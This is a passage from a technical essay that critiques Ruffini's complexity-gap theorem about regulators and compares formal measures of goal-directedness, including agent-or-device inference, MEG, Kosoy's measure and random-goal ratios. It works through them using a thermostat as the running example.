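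Together, these pairs hold a share of the total probability that does not shrink as the run gets longer and the gap grows, whereas the tail claim implies that it shrinks exponentially. The claim is therefore false as a general statement, even though the bound behind it is true. The worlds in the construction are artificial, but the universal prior includes them. Excluding them would require a prior about physical rooms, and the approach would then lose the generality that Ruffini presents as its advantage.

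Ruffini makes the same slip in an appendix, stating that the total probability of programs k bits longer than K(x) falls like 2^(−k). There can be about 2^k such programs, each with a probability of about 2^(−k), so their total probability can stay roughly constant as k grows. The version published in the journal *Entropy* in February 2026 repeats both claims.

### What a single run can show

Ruffini acknowledges that a gap in a single run does not prove that world and regulator share any information. It shows at most that the regulator and the results of the two runs, taken together, carry information about the world. In his example, R and E are independent strings of random bits, and W has a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere. Neither R nor E alone gives any information about W, but together they determine it, as an encrypted message and its key determine the original text.

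He also constructs a world that prints all zeros if the regulator begins with a long enough run of zeros, and otherwise prints a complex string stored in its program. A regulator with no other connection to this world can get a simple readout by starting with zeros. But the null regulator also sends zeros, so there is no gap, and the example as written shows only that the readout can be simple. If the trigger is a run of ones instead, an unrelated regulator that starts with ones produces a very large gap.

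Ruffini turns to probabilities because of these caveats, so his conclusion depends entirely on the tail claim. He does prove two narrower results that still hold. The first covers worlds in which every sequence of regulator signals leads to a different readout, as with the heater schedule. In such a world, a regulator that sends random signals achieves a gap of Δ bits with a probability of at most about 2^(1−Δ). The second applies if we can work out the regulator's whole program from the world and the readout. M is then at least K(R) − K(x), apart from small terms, or 115 bits for a 200-bit regulator and an 85-bit log. An ordinary thermostat meets neither condition, since many different thermostats would leave the same log in the same house.

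### Older theorems about regulators and models

Ruffini presents his result as a new form of the *good regulator theorem*, which the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is their average unpredictability. They showed that, among the regulators that minimize this entropy, the simplest act as a fixed function of the system's state. A "model" in this sense is only a mapping from states to responses. Ruffini notes that critics have found the definitions loose, and that the entropy measure can reward outcomes that are predictable for trivial reasons. His own measure can do so too, because a constant string has low complexity for the same reason that it has low entropy.

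The *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in the mid-1970s, requires more of the regulator but applies under narrower conditions. Its classical form covers linear systems whose laws do not change with time. To cancel every disturbance of a given kind perfectly, and to keep doing so when the system changes slightly, the regulator must contain a working copy of the process that generates the disturbances. To cancel a constant draught, for example, it needs an integrator, a component that adds up past errors and holds its output steady once the error is zero.

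An on/off thermostat has no integrator, which is consistent with its cycling around its target instead of settling there. Ruffini still credits it with a very compressed model, because its rule reflects facts about the room, for example that heating warms it. That may be right, but such a fact takes only a few bits, and his definition of M allows a margin of error that grows with the logarithm of the programs' length.

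A more recent approach measures information where a feedback controller uses it. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, cite Ruffini's framework as closely related but intervene on signals instead of comparing programs. They flip a single bit in one part of a system and check whether another part changes. For a simple task with a sensor, an internal channel and an actuator, they prove that successful regulation requires a minimum amount of information to pass along this path. The proof assumes that the challenges are unpredictable, that they call for different responses, and that they have no other route to the output. The 200-bit thermostat fits this result because the information passes through it and need not be stored in it beforehand.

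LuValle and colleagues also constructed controllers that transmit exactly the same information but produce opposite results. A household example would be a thermostat and an identical one with its relay wired backwards, since the heater depends equally on the sensor in both. Even if a large gap proved that a regulator has information about its world, we still would not know what it uses that information for.

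### The on/off theorem

The claim about an objective rests on a separate theorem. It relates the universal probabilities of the two readouts to the gap:

log₂ [m(x) / m(y)] = K(y) − K(x) ± a constant = Δ ± a constant.

For the spring logs, the on log is about 2^915 times as probable as the off log. Ruffini calls the logarithm of this ratio a universal Bayes factor for "on" over "off". It is largest when K(x) is smallest, and he concludes that on each run the regulator behaves as if it were minimising K(x). He ascribes to it the objective J(x) = K(y) − K(x), which is the gap.

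The proof applies the coding theorem to x and to y, then subtracts. It does not use the fact that the strings came from the same world, or that a regulator was involved with either, so the equation would also hold for the text of two novels. The ratio compares two strings under a single distribution, whereas a Bayes factor normally compares how well two hypotheses predict the same data.

The theorem also compares what the regulator did with only one alternative, sending zeros. Saying that it acted "as if it were minimising" would be informative only if the comparison included the other things it could have done. A thermostat without the ten faults would have produced a log about 80 bits shorter, so the actual thermostat did not minimise K(x). The equation would hold equally well for a regulator that shortened the log by a single bit, or for one that made it longer, with a negative Δ, though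 nobody would say that the second was trying to compress anything.

Ruffini describes the theorem as "a representation statement", not a mechanism, and stresses that the regulator R need not compute the Kolmogorov complexity K. This answers the objection that a thermostat cannot minimise a quantity that no program can compute, but not the objection that the thermostat's behaviour falls short of the minimum.

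### Always wrong is as simple as always right

Ruffini wants an objective that is "canonical (not post hoc)", one that nobody can invent after the fact to suit the behaviour. Description length meets this requirement, but it gives every regulator the same objective. A refrigerator, a car's cruise control and a thermostat would all be trying to shorten a readout, and the theorem does not distinguish a thermostat set to 21 degrees from one set to 18.

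The gap may even favour the wrong device. The table compares four possible outcomes in the spring example once the device is on, using the log that records only whether the room is within a degree of 21.

| With the device on | Log | Bits to describe it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps the room at 21 degrees, with ten faults | 990 zeros, 10 ones | about 85 | about 915 |
| It keeps the room at 18 degrees | 1,000 ones | a few | nearly 1,000 |
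| The heater jams on and the room is always too hot | 1,000 ones | a few | nearly 1,000 |
| The device makes the sensor stick at a normal reading | 1,000 zeros | a few | nearly 1,000 |

The working thermostat has the smallest gap of the four. If the sensor were stuck in both runs, comparing them would reveal the fault, because the log recorded with the device off would be simple too. The comparison fails if switching the device on makes the sensor stick.

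In January the thermostat scores even lower. The unheated room never comes within a degree of 21, so the off log is 1,000 ones, and the ten faults make the on log more complex than the off log. The gap is therefore negative at a time of year when the thermostat is most useful. Ruffini anticipates part of this problem and advises choosing a readout for which the null case is not trivially simple. The observer also has to choose the null case, which in Ruffini's thermostat example can be either a heater that is off or one that runs at a fixed rate.

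His best reply is that the readout should be a *task-weighted error*, meaning the system's distance from its target, weighted by what matters for the task. We could log 0 when the room is within a degree of 21 and the exact temperature otherwise. A jammed heater would then score badly, because the room would still warm and cool with the weather. A thermostat set to 18 would also score badly, because every small fluctuation around 18 would lengthen the log, while fluctuations around 21 would not. This solves the problem only because the observer has written 21 into the readout.

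An error signal without such a weighting is not enough. For independent, normally distributed readings, Ruffini gives the information per reading as ½ log(2πeσ²), where σ is the standard deviation. Halving σ saves one bit per reading. The average does not appear in the formula, so a room that is always about three degrees too cold scores as well as one on target if both fluctuate equally.

Some goals do not reduce complexity. Suppose a chess computer plays 1,000 games against a weak opponent. It wins every game when switched on and loses every game on time when switched off. The two records of results are equally simple, so the gap in complexity between them is about zero. If the readout is the list of moves instead, the list is longer and more complex when the computer is on. Ruffini could fairly reply that his subject is regulation, or keeping something steady, and that chess is not an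 example of it. In that case compression can be a sign of one family of goals, and we need some other reason to think that a given system has a goal of that kind.

Ruffini points to methods from other fields for finding more specific objectives. Inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning are used to find a cost or reward that the observed behaviour would optimise. In economics, revealed-preference theorems guarantee that a utility function exists if a person's choices are consistent across many occasions. All of these require assumptions or data beyond a single pair of logs.

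### The planner

Ruffini calls the map from the regulator's history to its next action, π_R, the "policy/planner". He lists it as one part of an agent, along with the other two results: a model, because M(W:R) > 0, and an objective, J.

The map π_R is the regulator's policy, which every deterministic regulator has, as Ruffini grants. It exists whether the gap is large, zero or negative, and even a heater that is stuck on has one. It is not a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because it does not take an objective as input and we cannot replace J with another.

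Ruffini argues that the planner reading is justified once we have established a model and an objective. That would be reasonable if both results were secure, since a policy that uses a model to serve an objective is close to what people mean by planning. However, the gap does not make a substantial model probable, and J is a name for the gap. His abstract's claim that the theory "implicates a planner" therefore rests only on the assumption that R is deterministic.

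Elsewhere, Ruffini uses "planning" in a much stronger sense. *The Agentic Compressor* (Ruffini, 2026) defines a planning engine as a module that selects actions by counterfactual simulation, which means working out what would happen under each option. A physicist does this when choosing which hypothesis to test. Ruffini also writes in the essay that a bimetallic strip, the bending metal part of an old thermostat, "functionally implements a model, an objective, and an action selector". The strip simulates nothing, and it would bend the same way even if it were not connected to a heater. The theorem's proof does not address how the regulator arrives at its actions, so it does not show that a large gap is evidence of simulation, although readers who meet the theorem before the stronger definition could easily suppose that it does.

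A follow-up, *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026), keeps the cautious wording that a regulator "can be read as-if acting through an objective and a planner". It adds that a persisting pattern is an agent only if the regulator that maintains it lies inside the pattern. On this view, a room kept warm by a thermostat outside its boundary is not an agent, but a house that includes the thermostat might be.

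Someone therefore has to draw the boundary before applying the theorem. In the published version of his paper, Ruffini suggests trying many boundaries, for instance in the Game of Life, and identifying agents as the parts that make the gap largest. This search would favour whatever leaves its surroundings simplest. A pattern that erased everything near it and left an empty grid could score higher than Dennett's chess player, whose streams of gliders keep the grid active for as long as the game lasts.

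## Measures that score a goal as an explanation of behaviour

Ruffini's gap compares a system switched on with the same system switched off, and it assigns every regulator the same objective. Several other measures compare two ways of predicting the same behaviour, one that uses a goal and one that does not. If the one that uses a goal predicts better or takes fewer bits to state, we have a reason to ascribe the goal. Dennett needed such a comparison to avoid ascribing goals to the lectern.

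Researchers who score a goal as an explanation of behaviour have to choose which goals to consider and what to compare them with. They also have to decide how a system with a given goal would behave, since almost nothing pursues a goal without mistakes. They make these choices differently, so the same thermostat can get the top score from one researcher and zero from another.

### Agent or device?

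Orseau and colleagues start from a record of a system's inputs and actions and calculate the probability that the system is an agent. In their terms, a *device* is a rule that turns the history so far directly into an action, while an *agent* takes actions that score well on some utility function. They combine many possible devices into one hypothesis and many possible agents into another. Every member gets a starting weight w, and the weights within each hypothesis add up to 1. The probability of the recorded actions under each hypothesis is then a weighted average:

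M_device = Σ w_d · P(actions | inputs, device d)

M_agent = Σ w_u · P(actions | inputs, agent with utility function u)

The two hypotheses start out equally likely, so Bayes' rule gives

**P(agent | record) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).**

Averaging over goals penalises choosing a goal after seeing the behaviour. With 50 equally weighted goals, the one that fits contributes a fiftieth of what it would contribute as the sole candidate.

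An agent in this model takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Orseau and colleagues average over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If each of T steps has a single best action and a system always takes it, the model assigns its actions a probability of 1/(T + 1), the average of (1 − ε)^T. In their experiments, devices can also err, with a separate error rate for each situation a device can distinguish.

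We can apply this to 100 readings from the simplified thermostat with a single threshold. Half the readings are below 21 degrees and half above, and the thermostat heats at every cold reading and idles at every warm one. A plain list of its actions takes 100 bits. Under the device hypothesis, the record has a probability of 1/51 for the cold readings times 1/51 for the warm ones, or 1/2,601. In the best code, an event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so this description takes 11.3 bits.

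For the agent hypothesis, suppose the candidate goals are to keep the room near 21, to make it as warm as possible and to make it as cool as possible. The first goal has a weight of a third and gives the record a probability of 1/101. The other two fit the record so badly that they add practically nothing. The total probability of the record under the agent hypothesis is therefore about 1/303, which corresponds to a description of 8.2 bits, and the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 90 per cent. If we add 47 more goals that each call for either constant heating or constant idling, the description grows to 12.3 bits and the probability that the thermostat is an agent falls to 34 per cent.

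Both descriptions save nearly 90 bits, and they differ by no more than about three. The thermostat is again a borderline case, and which description scores better depends on the number of goals on the list and the length of the record. With 10,000 readings and 50 goals, the probability of an agent rises to 98 per cent, although the thermostat's behaviour has not changed. This is because the device hypothesis has two error rates, one for cold readings and one for warm, while the agent hypothesis has only one, and the penalty for the extra error rate grows with the length of the record.

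### The grid-world tests

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a small walled grid containing four coloured balloons. The experimenter decides where it goes. Each candidate agent has the goal of reaching one of the four balloons. Each candidate device reacts to its last move and to the cell in front of it, which can be a wall, empty or one of the balloons. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 3 × 10¹⁴ possible deterministic rules.

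The table shows the number of bits needed to describe the triangle's moves under each hypothesis, converted from the natural logarithms in the paper. A ten-bit difference corresponds to odds of about a thousand to one.

| What the triangle did | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
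| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
| Changed its target on the way | 93 | 44 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The detour to the blue balloon still counts as the behaviour of an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get there. The random run shows a weakness in the final probability, which only compares the two hypotheses with each other, on the assumption that one of them is right. A plain list of 100 moves takes 200 bits, so neither hypothesis explains anything, yet the formula gives a 92 per cent probability of a device.

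When the triangle changed its target, describing it as an agent with one fixed goal took 133 bits. The device hypothesis needed 93, so it would have been preferred. When Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, the agent description shrank to 44 bits.

The choice of candidate goals and devices also favours one explanation or the other. Orseau and colleagues note that someone might say the wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls", and reply that a simple reactive rule accounts for its behaviour. They may be right, but the experiment did not compare the two explanations, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals. The devices could react only to the next cell, while an agent's best move depends on its position on the whole map. Some of the agents' lead on the way to the balloons may come from this extra information rather than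 from having a goal.

They also describe a universal version that avoids choosing a class of devices by including every program as a device and giving shorter programs more weight. However, one can write an interpreter that takes any utility function and works out the best actions. Every agent is then also a device, and its description as a device is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The agent hypothesis can therefore never lead by more than that fixed number of bits, however long the record is.

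To restore the contrast, Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. This would count the saving in calculation that matters in Dennett's Game of Life example. But their model doesn't count the time agents spend planning, so almost everything would then look like an agent. They propose to compensate by, for example, counting the length of a utility function twice, though that factor doesn't follow from the theory.

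### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than blind guessing does. They describe the system and its surroundings with a causal model, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and select one or more variables as decisions. They then work out what to expect of a decision-maker who pursues a given utility function U with an unknown degree of competence.

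For every average utility that is possible, they take the most random policy that achieves it. Randomness here means entropy, and choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything beyond the level of competence. When there is a single decision d and the system observes s, these policies have the form

π_β(d | s) = e^(β·E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ e^(β·E[U | d′, s]).

The number β expresses how rational the system is. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it takes the best action more and more reliably. At negative values it prefers the worse actions. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, is the predictive success of the best β, minus that of random guessing:

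**MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π_β(D | observations) − log(1/n_D) ) ]**

Here the sum runs over the decisions D, n_D is the number of actions available at each, and the average is over what the system actually does. For a series of decisions, β multiplies a value that also takes future utility into account.

Their example is a mouse that has cheese to its left or right and runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. Let U be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The policy with β = log 2 also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, so it predicts the mouse best. Its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, against log ½ = −0.69 for guessing. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, or one bit.

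A score of zero means that the goal does not help predict the system. This happens if the system acts at random, or if its actions cannot affect U, even when they seem to match it. The maximum is the sum of log n_D over all decisions, which a policy reaches if it is the only best policy for U. The maximum is higher for systems with more options. A chess player with 35 legal moves could score up to 5.1 bits a move, while a thermostat with two actions can score at most one bit a reading.

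The thermostat scores the maximum of one bit if we choose the right variable. Suppose the room is at 20 or 22 degrees, equally often, and heating raises it by a degree while idling lowers it by one. If utility is highest at 21 degrees, the thermostat always takes the only best action. Now suppose instead that heating always takes the room above 21 and idling always takes it below, and that we record only which side of 21 it ends up on. A utility function of this variable can only favour one side or neither, so it predicts the same chance of heating at both readings. The thermostat heats half the time, so no such function predicts its behaviour better than guessing, and its score is zero. MacDermott and colleagues accept that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables, and they interpret a low score as a lack of evidence in those variables, not as proof that there is no goal.

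When the goal is unknown, one can search for the utility function that gives the highest score. The search must exclude the system's own actions from the variables, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some utility function of its own actions. The search therefore uses utility functions over states of the world. This works only if the states do not reveal the actions. In a small room, a detailed enough temperature record shows when the heater was on, so some utility function of that record can again give the heater the maximum score, whatever it did.

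MEG also gives the same score for pursuing a goal perfectly and for thwarting it perfectly, so a thermostat with its relay wired backwards scores as high as a working one. With only two actions, averaging over ε from 0 to 1 in the agent-or-device comparison has the same effect, because an agent with ε = 1 always takes the action that is worse for its goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the MEG score negative for policies that do worse than random.

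The change of sign would not help with a heater that is stuck on. Suppose the room is cold at the first step and above 21 degrees from the second step onwards. The heater takes the right action once and the wrong action at the next 99 steps. The best β is then negative and predicts the wrong action 99 per cent of the time, which gives a score of 0.92 bits per step out of a possible one. With the sign added, the broken heater looks as if it is working strongly against the goal of 21 degrees, because MEG covers only the situations that the system encounters, and this heater hardly ever encounters a cold room.

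### The cliff experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row. Wind pushes it an extra square towards the cliff 30 per cent of the time. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal square, −10 for stepping on the cliff and −1 for any other square.

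The optimal policy scored 37.8 for the true reward when the goal was one square, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 when it was two, three and four squares. A larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the policy was pursuing it, although the score rose slightly between three squares and four. When a small neural network was used to find the best utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36 for every size. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the rewarded one predicted its behaviour better. The measure can therefore favour a goal that the designer did not set.

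In another test they replaced some of the best policy's moves with random ones. When a tenth of the moves were random, the true reward scored only 2.4, but a utility function found by the neural network still scored 26.1. The score for the true reward probably fell so steeply because MEG models a system as making serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas random moves are as frequent at the edge of a cliff as anywhere else. In Orseau and colleagues' model, agents err at the same rate no matter how serious the mistake is, so that model would fit these policies much better.

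The theory also includes a theorem that if a system affects a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome. A thermostat that affects people's comfort only through room temperature must score at least as well for temperature as for comfort. We can therefore find evidence of a goal without following the system's effects into the distant future, but this kind of evidence never gives us a reason to say that the thermostat's goal is comfort rather than a room temperature of 21 degrees.

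### Goals that are simpler than the behaviour

A goal is of little use as an explanation if it takes as long to state as the behaviour itself. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy builds this requirement into the measure and considers every utility function that a program can compute. We credit the system with a utility function U and a prior ζ, which represents its beliefs before it has observed anything. We then look for the simplest policy π′ that would do at least as well as the actual policy π, judged by U and ζ. The score is

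**g(π) = max over U and ζ of [ min K(π′) − K(U, ζ) ],**

where the minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π. In words, a policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some U and ζ, every policy that does as well is at least g bits more complex than U and ζ together. Kosoy's own name for the 2023 version is the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM.

Comparing the goal with the simplest equally good policy prevents a system from scoring highly just because it is complicated. If a thermostat also plays a long, patternless series of beeps, its policy is complex, but the beeps don't raise its score because a silent thermostat would keep the room at 21 just as well. The score cannot exceed K(π), since π itself is one of the equally good policies. Kosoy therefore interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to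 its agency.

The definition also gives a score of about zero to a utility function that rewards only the system's actual behaviour. Suppose the system's policy takes 2,000 bits to describe, and let U be 1 if the system does exactly what this policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. No other policy does as well, so the first term is K(π), or 2,000 bits. U also takes about 2,000 bits, because it has to contain a description of the policy, and anyone who has U can work out the policy by checking which actions it rewards. The difference is therefore about zero.

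The same applies to a heater that looks up each of 1,000 possible readings in a table filled in by tossing coins. Its policy takes about 1,000 bits to describe, but so does a goal that specifies this table. A short goal, such as keeping the room warm, does not raise the score, because some simple policy will usually achieve it as well as the random table does. Kosoy conjectures that random policies generally score low, but has not proved it.

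Systems that pursue a simple goal very well pose a problem. Suppose the rules of chess, the goal of winning and some beliefs about the opponent take 5,000 bits to state, and a program that searches every line of play to the end takes another 2,000. The resulting 7,000-bit program plays perfectly, though it would take an absurdly long time to move. No chess player, however good, can therefore score more than 2,000 bits for this goal. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raised a general form of this objection, and Kosoy agreed that it was important. She regards the version of the measure based on Kolmogorov complexity as a toy model.

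Her more realistic version also penalises computing time and memory, both when the policy runs and when someone prepares it in advance. It adds the logarithm of the time to the length of the program, so searching through 2^n possibilities adds about as much to the total as writing down n bits. A good chess program could then score well, because programs that play as well would have to be either long or slow. But someone has to decide how much weight to give time relative to length, and an observer with a fast computer might choose a different weight from one working by hand.

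An ordinary thermostat scores close to zero on either version, because the rule "heat when the reading is below 21" is hardly longer than the goal "keep the room at 21". If its program takes 200 bits, it can score at most 200. Changing the programming language can shift the score by a constant, which for a program this short may be larger than the score itself. AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable world and maximises its expected reward, has a policy that no program can carry out, and its score is infinite.

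Kosoy proposes to identify a system's goal as the utility function that scores highest or close to it. She expects this to work only for highly agentic systems and says there is no canonical utility function for a rock. Her first conjecture, that two utility functions with the same AIXI policy must be nearly equivalent, was false. If an agent never takes a certain action, one can change the utility of everything that would follow it without changing what the agent does, as long as the action stays unattractive.

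### Choosing goals at random

If a policy is the best one for many different goals, this might be a sign that it is the sort of policy that goals produce. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, makes this idea into a ratio. We can draw a policy by choosing every action at random, or we can draw a reward function at random and take a policy that is optimal for it. Goal-directedness is then

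G(π) = P(π | random reward function) / P(π | random actions).

They generate many policies in both ways and train a classifier to tell which way a policy came from, so they do not need to calculate either probability. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward function, G is p/(1 − p). In another version they draw *sparse* reward functions, which give a reward in only a few places, as a simple substitute for Kosoy's preference for short utility functions.

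We can work out G directly for the room in which heating always takes the temperature above 21 and idling always takes it below. There are four policies, each with a probability of a quarter when we choose actions at random. Suppose we draw a reward between −1 and 1 for each of the four combinations of room state and action, and discount future rewards by 0.9 per step.

| Policy | How often it is optimal | G |
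|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 29% | 1.17 |
| Heater stuck on | 34% | 1.36 |
| Heater stuck off | 34% | 1.36 |
| Thermostat wired backwards | 3% | 0.12 |

A stuck heater ranks above the thermostat on G. The thermostat keeps alternating between two rewards, so it is optimal only if their average is high. A stuck heater soon collects the same reward at every step, so it is optimal if that one reward is high. The backwards thermostat stays in whichever state it starts in, which is optimal only if both states are about equally good. G therefore depends on how many goals a policy would serve, and does not measure how well any particular goal explains the policy.

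Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions. Their classifiers could distinguish policies derived from a reward function from random ones, mainly because optimal policies stayed in the same state less often. The same features were not enough to distinguish sparse rewards from dense ones. In one test on a simulated taxi, Xu and Rivera took trained policies and made the taxi move in about half the states where it had stayed put. The classifiers rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals, which suggests that they had learned to recognise movement rather than the pursuit of a goal.

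They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in a sequence, and others from a single random token. A classifier could distinguish the two kinds by their internal activations, even after training on a different set of problems. But learning from few tokens is only analogous to having a sparse reward, and a detectable difference in how the models were trained is weak evidence that they pursue different goals.

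### Utility as description length

John Wentworth (2021) shows in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* that any utility function u can be rewritten as a code that gives short descriptions to states with high utility and long ones to states with low utility. We choose a positive number α and give each state x a probability P(x) proportional to e^(αu(x)). The best code for these probabilities uses −log₂ P(x) bits for state x. Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the expected number of bits.

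Suppose a room can be too cold, right or too warm, with utilities of 0, 3 and 0. If α is the natural logarithm of 2, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The code takes 3.3 bits to describe a room that is too cold or too warm, and 0.3 bits to describe one that is right. A thermostat that warms the room from too cold to right shortens the description by three bits, one for each unit of utility gained.

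The expected number of bits is the entropy of the room's actual behaviour, which is low if the room is predictable, plus a measure of how far that behaviour is from the probabilities in the code. Ruffini's complexity gap resembles the entropy term, which is why a room held steadily at 18 degrees scored as well on it as one held at 21. The target affects the second term because we wrote it into the code.

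Every utility function over a finite set of states has such a code, even one that fits no system, so Wentworth's result translates goals into codes but does not test whether a system has a goal. A commenter added that the saving in description length can be small even when the goal is very important to the agent. If a world takes 100 bits to describe and an agent hates a random quarter of its states, knowing that the agent has succeeded rules out only that quarter, and describing one of the remaining states still takes 99.58 bits.

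### Measures that start from a known task

Since 2025, several researchers have measured how fully a system pursues a goal they have given it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a scale on which 0 is random performance and 1 is the best that the model's own abilities allow. In one task, a model has to measure blocks and build a tower. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does its best with the measurements it has. The scale therefore separates a lack of effort from a lack of skill, whereas MEG combines the two in a single number, β. To use the scale, researchers have to estimate the model's abilities, and a score above 1 means that they have underestimated them.

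*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines an *intention quotient* for a system that might be trying to bring about a certain outcome:

ρ = (P_system − P_worst) / (P_best − P_worst).

Each P is the probability of the outcome under the system's own policy, the best available policy or the worst. Suppose the outcome is that a room is at 21 degrees at eight in the evening. If its probability is 95 per cent under the best policy, 5 per cent under the worst and 86 per cent under the thermostat's own, the quotient is 0.9. The difference between best and worst, here 90 percentage points, is called *agency*. In a July heatwave it might be only two points, and then even a high quotient is hardly evidence of intention, because the thermostat could do little to change the outcome.

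Neither score compares the goal with a rival explanation. A heater that is stuck on would get a quotient near 1 for the goal of keeping the room warm, even though being stuck explains everything it does. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It compares an agent's actions with an optimal policy, changes the environment to see whether the behaviour holds up, and examines the agent's internal representations. This method can provide evidence about representations that behavioural scores cannot, but it also starts with a candidate goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both behavioural and internal measures and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

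We could also start by measuring how effective a system is at getting things that are useful for almost any goal, such as energy or room for manoeuvre. We could then compare equally effective systems and treat what still differs between them as their goals. A factory that fills the world with paperclips and one that fills it with staples would secure energy in much the same way and differ mainly in what they made. Two thermostats set to 18 and 21 degrees are also equally effective and differ only in their settings.

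This approach works only if we can change the goal without changing how effective the system is. In a system that assigns a value to every situation, most of the values depend on other values. For example, if an agent can go from a starting point to either of two final states, the value of the starting point has to equal the value of the better one. Only the values of the final states can express a goal, and changing the others arbitrarily would make the agent inconsistent without giving it a different goal. A thermostat has a dial that changes its goal, but nobody knows in general which changes to a brain or a neural network would alter only its goal.

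### Why the thermostat's score varies

The table compares the four measures that need no prior knowledge of the goal.

| Measure | Goals considered | How a system with a goal behaves | Can we calculate it? | The thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or device | A list or class chosen in advance | Errs equally often whatever the cost | Yes, in small worlds | From 34% to 98% in the examples above |
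| MEG | Functions of chosen variables | Makes costly mistakes less often | Yes, in small worlds | The maximum or zero, depending on the variable |
| Random goals | Reward functions drawn at random | Acts optimally or nearly so | By training a classifier | 1.17, where 1 is chance |
| Goal-directed intelligence | All computable utility functions | Does better than any policy not much longer than the goal | No | About zero |

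The measures also treat the environment differently. Calculating MEG requires running other policies in the system's environment, so a recording of its behaviour is not enough. Orseau and colleagues can work from a recording, but they need a model of the environment to know which actions would have been best. Kosoy ascribes beliefs to the system as well as a goal, so a thermostat with a candle under its sensor can count as acting sensibly on a false belief, as Bennett's kind of explanation requires.

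Some of the disagreement about the thermostat is only apparent. MEG gives it the maximum score because it always takes the best action for its goal, while Kosoy's measure gives it almost zero because taking the best action is so easy. Both results can be right, since the thermostat can pursue its goal perfectly even if mentioning the goal barely shortens a description of its behaviour. However, when the same thermostat scores 34 per cent with one list of goals and 90 per cent with another, the difference comes entirely from the researcher's choices.

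The measures also differ in how they handle a goal that simply demands whatever the system does. In the grid world, the list of goals did not include it. CliffWorld excluded it by applying utility functions to squares on the grid rather than to moves. Xu and Rivera include such goals but draw them at random along with all the others. Only Kosoy's measure assesses the goal itself and excludes it for being too long, but this measure relies on a quantity that no program can compute.

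## The view that every deterministic system can be given a goal

Kosoy's measure excludes a goal that consists of doing whatever the system does, because such a goal takes too long to state. McGregor and colleagues allow such goals and show that every deterministic system then behaves exactly as an ideal agent with some goal would, and that any other behaviour would serve that goal less well. They explain the result for cognitive scientists in one paper, and McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove it in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*.

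Their starting point is McGregor's 2017 definition of as-if agency. A system is an as-if agent if its effects on its surroundings are roughly the decisions that would be rational under some theory of rationality, given certain beliefs and goals. A system is therefore an as-if agent only relative to a theory and to particular beliefs and goals. In the later papers, a rational agent is one that maximises the probability that some event, called success, happens at least once.

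### Transducers and teleo-environments

A *transducer* describes a system purely by its behaviour. It produces an output, possibly at random, then receives an input and turns into another transducer, which may behave differently. One example is the thermostat that switches the heater on below 20.5 degrees and off above 21.5. After a reading of 20, it becomes a transducer that would keep the heater on at 21, whereas after a reading of 22 it becomes one that would keep the heater off at 21. A policy is a transducer that receives sensor readings and produces actions, and it is deterministic if only one action is possible at each step.

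A *teleo-environment* is a transducer that receives the system's actions and produces the system's readings. At each step it also signals success or no success, but the system never receives this signal. The teleo-environment represents what an observer takes the system to believe about its surroundings and what goal the observer takes it to have. The system's policy is optimal for that teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher chance of at least one success. When the policy is optimal, McGregor and colleagues consider it permissible to ascribe those beliefs and that goal to the system.

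The teleo-environment need not resemble the system's real surroundings. For example, we could credit a thermostat lying on a workbench with the belief that it is heating a room.

### Why every deterministic policy is the best for something

According to the theorem, every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment, and only deterministic policies are ever uniquely optimal. The uniqueness condition is needed to exclude random policies. If success is impossible whatever the system does, all policies are equally good, so even a heater that follows coin tosses is optimal.

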